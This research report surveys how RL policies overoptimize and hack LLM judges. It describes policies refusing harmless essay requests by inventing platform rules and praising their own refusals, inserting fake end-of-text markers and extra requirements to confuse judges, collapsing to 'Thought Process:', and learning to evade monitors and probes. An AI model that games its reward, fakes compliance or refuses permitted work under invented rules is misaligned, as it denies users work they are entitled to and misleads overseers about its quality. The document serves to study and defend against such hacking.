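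Memorized test questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently become better at answering questions in that format, which is a real skill but less impressive than the broad progress their scores seemed to show.

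Equal preparation also makes different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order therefore rose from 76% to 88%.

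In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on a math benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset used to prepare it. Their alternative needs only one labeled example, which it uses to teach the model the format through reinforcement learning. The model then answers each benchmark question many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. Before this preparation, math models with extra reasoning training outscored their common base model by an average of 27 points. Afterward, the gap nearly disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept a consistent advantage.

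These experiments mostly used questions with a known correct answer. With an LLM judge, equal preparation would mean training every model toward that judge by the same amount before comparing them. This could make rankings fairer, but it would inflate the scores further, and models might still differ in how easily they learn the judge's preferences. The method also measures what a model could do after more training, while most people want to know how good the released version is. Outsiders generally can't retrain the commercial models at the top of a leaderboard on equal terms, because their weights are secret.

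## Can ordinary training against a judge produce the answers an attacker would write?

Choosing the best of 27 model variants only weakly optimizes toward a judge. Reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly, because the judge may score more than a million answers in one run. In one 2026 experiment, a small model trained this way learned to refuse harmless requests, invent rules that forbade them, and praise its own refusals. These answers fooled two strong LLM judges, although nobody had set out to attack them.

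### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training pushes a policy further toward an imperfect reward. The reward came from a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one, whose score they defined as the true reward.

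The distance d measures how far training has moved a policy from the original. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the original.

Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest:

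- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β log d)
- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − βd)

R is the true reward gained since the start. The constant α describes how fast it rises, and β how strongly further optimization lowers it again. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the distance is its square root. Keeping the best of 16 answers, as one AlpacaEval entry did, therefore gives a distance of about 1.35. The researchers fitted this curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up well when tested on samples of up to 60,000.

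Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 in a reinforcement learning run. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1. True reward therefore peaks at d = e ≈ 2.7, where its value is βd ≈ 1.36. Further training lowers it, and by d ≈ 7.4 the policy is no better than it was at the start. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to stop training.

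One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, at 0.23, and a tornado highest among a hundred, at 0.90. The true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are noisy, and the true score on this one recovered with far more samples, but averages over many questions followed the curve.

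The researchers think true reward falls mainly because the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and in these new answers, features such as length may no longer correlate with quality. Larger reward models and more data made the decline milder. The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy left the true reward at any given distance about the same, so it acted like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

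*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The exact shape of the curve is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

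Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for more capable policies, which could actively manipulate the reward model. They also treated the large reward model's score as the true score, so their experiment could not detect a policy that fooled the large model too.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Many recent experiments train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the policy's other answers to the same prompt, which together form a group, and computes the answer's advantage:

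advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead saves a lot of computation.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small bias. If a judge scores four answers 7, 7, 7 and 9, the last has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.2 produce the same advantages. When answers are otherwise equally good, a phrase that adds 0.2 points can therefore affect the policy as strongly as an improvement that adds 2 points.

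### Training against judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted Gao and colleagues' design to LLM judges. Their gold-standard judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of its scored examples.

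Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through a round of GRPO that rewarded accurate scores. The team then used each judge's scores as the reward for training three small policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

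With the non-reasoning judges, true reward rose and then fell, much as it had in 2022. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the drop, and neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths the team tried.

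Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly much faster. Researchers would usually take this result to mean that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### The trick that fooled the gold-standard judge

The researchers then read the answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The trained Llama model refused to write the essay, citing "platform policy", and offered help with other topics. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response and a comment that the refusal was correct and well explained. In the rest of the output, it quoted an invented policy against writing essays, personal development plans and advice on habits, and repeated that the request violated this policy.

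The policy wrote all of this in its answer, but gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real. It concluded in its written reasoning that the refusal was appropriate and contained nothing adversarial, and it gave a score of 9. The policy used the same strategy throughout the about 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

No human raters scored these answers, but refusing to write a harmless essay is clearly a failure. Both kinds of judge therefore led to reward hacking, which gpt-oss-120b detected in one case and rewarded in the other.

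The judges' prompt already included defenses. Because preliminary runs had produced adversarial answers, the researchers had put markers around each answer, told the judge to treat everything between them as the answer, and told it to give very low scores to text designed to get a high score. After discovering the refusals, they rewrote the prompt again to target this trick and added rules to the system message, which models are supposed to prioritize, but the gold-standard judge still did not detect the trick.

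These defenses make the result more impressive, but they may also have shaped it by blocking simpler tricks and leaving this one as the easiest to find. Self-praise has appeared elsewhere, though. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier project in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge. The project's developers added rubric criteria against the practice.

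### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

The table compares five of the Qwen3 judges. An agreement of 100 means a judge's scores always matched gpt-oss-120b's, and 0 means they matched no better than chance.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
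| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard equally well but led to opposite results. Agreement on existing answers is weak evidence of how a judge will respond to the unusual answers that training produces.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that such detailed supervision may work better than scores alone. Another explanation, which they did not test, is that the imitating judges also learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots. A policy that learned to fool an imitating judge would then also fool gpt-oss-120b, while a trick that exploited some other judge's flaw would not. This would resemble preference leakage, except that here the judge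 is the student model.

The team also varied how much the 8B judge reasoned, training versions that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. Policies trained against the 43-token judge hacked it more severely than those trained against the 200-token judge hacked theirs. Policies trained against the 982-token judge scored higher with gpt-oss-120b, on average, than either of the other groups. A higher score from gpt-oss-120b is not by itself evidence of better answers, though, because it also gave high scores to the policy that invented rules, which was trained against the 4B reasoning judge.

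### The trick carried over to another judge

Liu and colleagues also tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard with 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. These prompts were of a different kind from those used in training. The judge, GPT-4.1, was not used in training either, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

The researchers trained a second Llama policy on a judge that compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long on the same hardware, because the judge had to compare every pair of answers in a group.

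The table gives win rates with style control, a statistical correction for length and formatting. The baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
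| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The results don't include Llama 3.1 8B before training, so the exact gain is unknown. But Nemotron, a Llama model almost nine times as large, scored only 36.4% and 8.2%, which suggests that most of the trained policies' scores were inflation. GPT-4.1 gave the pairwise policy a higher win rate than GPT-4.1's own answers. Style control offered little protection, since the pairwise policy's win rates without it were 99.2% and 97.2%.

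The pairwise policy learned a somewhat different trick. Its outputs contained false end-of-text markers, repeated self-praise, and a restatement of the user's request with extra requirements that the answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the extra requirements as the user's own, which put the other answer at a disadvantage.

An attacker might have written much the same text. Like the null model, these outputs confused the judge about which part of its prompt was which. But the null model's creators designed it to do this, whereas the policy learned the trick from scores alone. Training a policy with a reasoning judge was also expensive, taking about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, while the search behind the null model cost less than $100. A developer could end up with such a policy by accident, though a cheater would have little reason to train one.

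The success on Arena-Hard matters most for that developer, because developers commonly check for reward hacking by running a separate benchmark with a different judge. Here the false improvement would have passed that check, but reading a few answers would have exposed it immediately.

It is unclear how often tricks carry over like this. The two Qwen policies did not match Llama's performance on Arena-Hard, a gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models. The pairwise experiment used only one policy. All the policies were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the trick appeared only after long training. Larger models might find such tricks sooner, or they might already write answers good enough that refusing wouldn't raise their scores. Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy over-optimized about as much as a 1.2B one, but those models were far weaker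 than today's.

### A policy that answered "Thought Process:"

Training can also fail much faster and more crudely. The research behind *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a failed training run. A team from Tencent and three universities was training Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions, with the larger Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The judge received a correct reference answer to each question and only had to decide whether the smaller model's answer matched it. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

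During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, the researchers tested the policy on 5,000 other questions. For 94% of them, its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of its other responses were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

This run used REINFORCE, an older algorithm, with a small KL penalty and a single pass through 30,000 questions. So a policy can find a serious flaw without GRPO or unusually long training. Giving the judge the correct answer did not prevent the collapse.

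The team next gave ten empty responses to a range of judges, on questions from five datasets. The responses included a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in four languages. The false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepted as correct. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of whether judges recognize correct answers.

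| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

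On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5 72B was about as accurate as GPT-4o, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B was less accurate but accepted empty responses much less often. A developer choosing the most accurate Qwen judge in the table would have picked the 72B model, which caused the collapse.

The researchers suggest that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. In a test that supports this, they removed the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions. Judges often need to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, so removing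 them isn't a general solution.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B model. More reasoning therefore does not reliably protect a judge, even against a response with no content.

### Training the judge on empty answers

The team repaired the flaw by training the judge on an existing set of 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 new examples. To make the new examples, they had GPT-4o-mini solve questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it incorrect. A typical example was a statement that the problem required finding a median and an average. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new data.

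The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and 32B on the combined set. The fine-tuned 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and at most 2.9% for any one response on any one dataset. It still judged ordinary answers accurately, scoring 94.5% on VerifyBench. On 500 answers, its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the same as GPT-4o's.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7B model on only the original 160,000 examples, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, down from 12.6% for the untuned model. But its worst rate was still 11.5%. A policy can exploit a judge with just one response that works, so lowering the worst rate may matter more than lowering the average.

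The repair also worked against blank spaces and punctuation, which look nothing like the truncated sentences. But the paper reports no new training run against the repaired judge, so it does not show whether a policy would have found another flaw. The researchers suggest testing phrases that usually come late in a solution, such as claims to be checking the answer.

### A less obvious case

A hacked answer can look normal. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a project that trained four small models with GRPO on four mixtures of rewards, in 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3 4B was trained against a GPT-4o judge that compared its answers to factual questions with the correct ones. After about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted about 95% of the model's answers to a separate set of questions, up sharply from about 5%.

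At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Su doesn't explain why the acceptance rate is so far below the 95% peak. The policy had learned to write headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. When the team formatted other models' answers similarly without changing their content, those models' scores on the same questions rose by 11 to 12 points. Many commercial chatbots write in a similar style, so a quick reading might not have revealed the problem.

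One of the 12 runs with an LLM judge behaved this way, and none of the four that used only a math reward did. The team then replaced its long grading prompt with a five-line one and hasn't seen the problem since. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the team uses the new prompt for both training and evaluation, so a trick that works on it might go unnoticed.

### Can repeated repairs keep up?

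Developers can also vary the reward during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy can't rely on the same criteria every time. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparisons fair. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a health benchmark and up to 7% on a research one, and narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's.

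Another approach is to retrain the judge periodically on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reward models, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances from each round add up to d. Splitting training into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final true reward. In the earlier example, where β is 0.5 and d is 2.7, two rounds would raise the true reward from about 1.36 to 2.30.

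That estimate assumes the new labels are correct. People would easily have recognized "Thought Process:" as a bad answer, and so would a judge with a low false-positive rate on empty responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from gpt-oss-120b, which gave top marks to refusals based on invented rules. Retraining on those labels would have taught the new judge to reward such refusals too.

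## Which of a judge's flaws does training exploit?

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answers, but a policy that hacks its reward tends to settle on one or two. GRPO can only reinforce an answer that the policy has written and the judge has rewarded, so a flaw matters in training only if the policy comes across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to predict, before training, which flaw a policy would exploit first.

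### Exposure

Their prediction combines two rates. One is the judge's false-positive rate for a pattern, and the other is the policy's propensity for it, the share of its answers that consist of that pattern. The product is the pattern's exposure, which Lyu and colleagues express as a number of rewarded answers per training step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

In a hypothetical example, a training run generates 256 answers per step. Lone brackets make up 0.5% of the policy's answers, and the judge accepts 90% of them. The bare claim "The answer is correct" makes up 2% of answers, and the judge accepts it 50% of the time. Each step therefore rewards about 1.2 brackets (256 × 0.005 × 0.9) and 2.6 claims (256 × 0.02 × 0.5), so training should amplify the claim first. Someone deliberately cheating the same judge would choose the bracket, because they can submit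 any text and the judge accepts the bracket more often.

### A test with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns known to fool judges, including single symbols, gibberish and openers such as "Thought process:". The policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, answered math problems, and the judge compared its answers with the correct ones.

To control propensity, the researchers took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these shares so that every pattern had each share once. They then measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and each policy's propensities on 4,000 answers per set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates. After recording their predictions, they trained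 for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

The 36 main experiments used seven judges, three of which were controls with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

| Highest-ranked pattern by | Runs in which it was exploited first |
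|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. The false-positive rate also predicted well which patterns were exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time by false-positive rate and 97.4% of the time by exposure.

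Six further runs, each starting from a different version of the policy, used only two patterns. These were chosen so that exposure and one of the single rates predicted different patterns would take over. In one run, the judge accepted 90% of empty explanations and 61% of empty claims of expertise, but the policy wrote the claims 3.6 times as often, and they took over at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take over in all six runs.

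Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation, with the number of training steps before exploitation roughly inversely proportional to exposure. For an exposure of 2.6, as in the invented example, the researchers' fitted curve predicts exploitation at about step 105, with a 90% range of roughly 55 to 200. These step counts depend on the training settings and would not apply to another setup.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first takeover. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later replaced the one that took over first. Early in training, the judge rejects most answers to hard problems, so a pattern it accepts even half the time does better than average. Once that pattern appears in most answers, the other can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. The false-positive rate therefore matters more as training continues.

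Fixing one flaw did not help for long either. In two runs, the researchers used a rule to reject the pattern that had taken over before, but another pattern took over only 10 and 20 steps later, respectively, than the first had.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred in the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, produced any.

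GRPO's group-relative rewards explain much of the difference. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, an accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The advantage is 1.62 when the judge accepts two of the eight answers and 0.54 when it accepts six. In the actual runs, vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so each successful trick earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

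Honest answers also succeed more often on easy problems. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time therefore scores above average on a hard problem but below average on an easy one, so training discourages it on easy problems. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

Other experiments link difficulty to hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3 4B on coding problems with a loophole in the tests and planted no hacks in the policy. The model learned to hack in all ten runs on hard problems and in six of ten when the mix included easier ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles with loopholes, without training them, and most of the models cheated more as the puzzles got harder.

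### Flaws that training never finds

An attack can fool a judge reliably and still never appear in training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their policy before planting the 14 patterns, and only 19 answers matched any of them. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 rewarded answers per step. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92, about 70 times as high. The three control runs used the most vulnerable judge, and none led to exploitation within 300 steps.

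Other policies do find such flaws without help. The policy in the single-token study collapsed into writing "Thought Process:" although nobody had planted the phrase. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes another experiment in which five of ten runs on math problems collapsed. Most of those policies learned within about 170 steps to submit empty answers. Whether a policy finds a flaw may depend on what it already tends to write. A policy that already starts its answers with a stock phrase only has to stop there, while one that never writes a lone bracket gives training nothing to reinforce.

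An exposure audit also covers only the patterns someone thought to list. It would probably have missed the refusals based on invented rules that Liu and colleagues found after long training, because the untrained policy is unlikely to have written anything like them. Training may have built them from simpler habits that each raised the reward a little. Low exposure is good evidence that a known pattern won't dominate early in training, but weak evidence that a long run is safe.

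There is little evidence on larger policies. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Training should still exploit only the flaws that a larger model's outputs expose, since it can only reinforce what the model writes, but larger models could tend to write very different things.

### A more accurate judge can be exploited more

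Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small judge to recognize correct math answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But when they trained a policy against the improved judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, and GPT-4o's assessment of the answers later fell steeply. The policy had started submitting single symbols and gibberish. This did not happen in their runs with the original, less accurate judge.

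Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges on hard problems, with three runs each.

| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Accepts a lone "{" | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Runs with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Fine-tuning improved the judge on ordinary answers but made it worse on empty ones. Empty answers hardly affect an accuracy test because ordinary policies rarely produce them. The original judge also had flaws, but in two of its three runs no pattern had enough exposure for training to exploit it.

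A judge can be both accurate and hard to exploit. xVerify, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, was 98.5% accurate and accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. No policy exploited it in six runs. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify and saw no hacking. They suggest that written reasoning gives a bad answer more opportunities to mislead a judge. Recently released judges can still be vulnerable. Of two Qwen judges released in 2026, Qwen3.6 35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8 27B never did.

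A judge that makes strictly fewer errors can still do more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted answers close to the correct one. When the checker accepted near misses both above and below the correct answer, the policies' accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, probably because the reward consistently pushed their answers too high or too low.

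### Biases that accompany good work

A judge's bias toward style differs from a willingness to accept empty answers because the favored feature can appear in both good and bad answers. Wang and colleagues studied such biases with CHERRL, the training setup behind their self-praise experiment. Its second judge can add a bonus for any chosen feature, set at 0.5 points in these experiments. The setup records the bonus separately from the ordinary score, so researchers can see when hacking begins.

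Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on two tasks, answering health questions (HealthBench) and following detailed instructions (VerInstruct). Each task had four versions: one rewarded particular words, one a warm tone (for example, good wishes), one self-praise, and one a fixed format. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight versions.

For each feature, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well than in answers that did not, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

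| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the feature was more closely associated with good answers. A likely reason is that training on quality also makes such a feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Six runs are too few to rule out other causes, such as how often the policy used each feature to begin with. The researchers suspect that hacking didn't appear in the other two settings because the features were too rare, which fits the idea that hacking depends on how often the policy has a chance to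 collect the bonus.

Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. They modified a checker to accept any answer that contained a specific word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its correct reasoning and added the word in front. When it was "python", the policy wrote fake code and made up the result. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Phrases that were rare at first could still spread if they accompanied correct work, but those that accompanied wrong answers tended to fade. Random errors in the checker mostly just slowed learning.

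So a bias that accompanies good work may be found sooner but do less damage. The HealthBench runs point the same way.

| Training | HealthBench score | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary judge | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for warm tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

After training on the ordinary judge, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench. Adding a bonus for self-praise lowered that score to 36.1, below the model's score before training. Adding a bonus for a warm tone instead lowered it by only 4.2 points.

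Arena-Hard scores showed little of this damage. The models trained with bonuses for words or tone scored about as well as the model trained without a bonus. On VerInstruct, a developer who relied on Arena-Hard to check for reward hacking would have chosen the self-praising model, which scored 10.5 to the ordinary model's 8.5. But on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the ordinary one 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features.

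A real judge's biases overlap, and they are more complex and less consistent than the bonuses in CHERRL. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a policy can respond to a bias than of how often ordinary training leads to hacking.

### Can an audit predict when hacking will start?

Propensities and false-positive rates can rank a judge's known flaws, but the timing of hacking also depends on how the developer trains. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach a rate of one hack in every two answers. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem could substantially change how long this took.

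This does not contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within runs that all used the same settings. But it means a safe result under one set of settings may not hold under another. For instance, generating more answers per problem gives a policy more chances to find a rare hack.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to account for these settings. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, hack or fail in some other way. At each step, it draws a set of answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all problems using patterns learned from earlier runs. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when hacking typically starts in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%.

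The researchers then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems made hacking begin earlier, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where correct answers were too rare to compete with hacks. Putting the easy problems first can therefore have the opposite effect from making the whole set easier. These loopholes were in tests of computer code, and nobody has yet tried the simulator on the biases of an LLM judge.

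### Reading the training logs

A developer can also look for hacking in the answers a policy gives during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that does this from the logs, without seeing the judge's separate scores. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures how common that feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

Across the six hacked CHERRL runs, the best version of the agent was off by an average of 20 steps in identifying when hacking began. General coding agents based on Claude were off by 45 to 70 steps on average, although they also recognized that something was wrong in every run. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help.

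The simple monitor probably failed because a polite closing line looks suspicious only when compared across training, where it was rare at step 50 and appeared in nearly every answer by step 150. The full agent cost about five cents per run, so price is not much of an obstacle. But all six test runs contained hacking with a single planted bias, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would separate several biases at once.

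### Penalizing hacks during training

Detection only helps if the developer acts on it. The developer can have a monitor check every answer and reduce the reward when it flags a suspected hack, but the policy can then learn to evade the monitor too. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defenses against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

Wong and colleagues ran one of the more thorough tests, with ten runs for most designs. Their monitors were either LLM judges or probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. In the coding task, most policies trained under a basic monitor of either kind still learned to hack.

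A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because a policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With the 90% version, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns, and a policy that learns them can again earn more reward by hacking than by making an honest attempt.

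Switching to a different judge after training did not reliably reveal the problem. Four LLM judges performed similarly before training, although the more capable ones were more robust monitors. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the policy had never encountered. The policy had learned, at least to some extent, to mislead judges in general.

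Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. In the harshest setup, 40% of runs degenerated into mostly wrong answers. Combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold for suspicion and easier problems worked better. In a medical task where the policy could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the combination reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor. In a biography task where the policy could earn reward by inventing facts, it reduced hacking by 86.2 points, whereas a basic judge monitor had not reduced it at all and an improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

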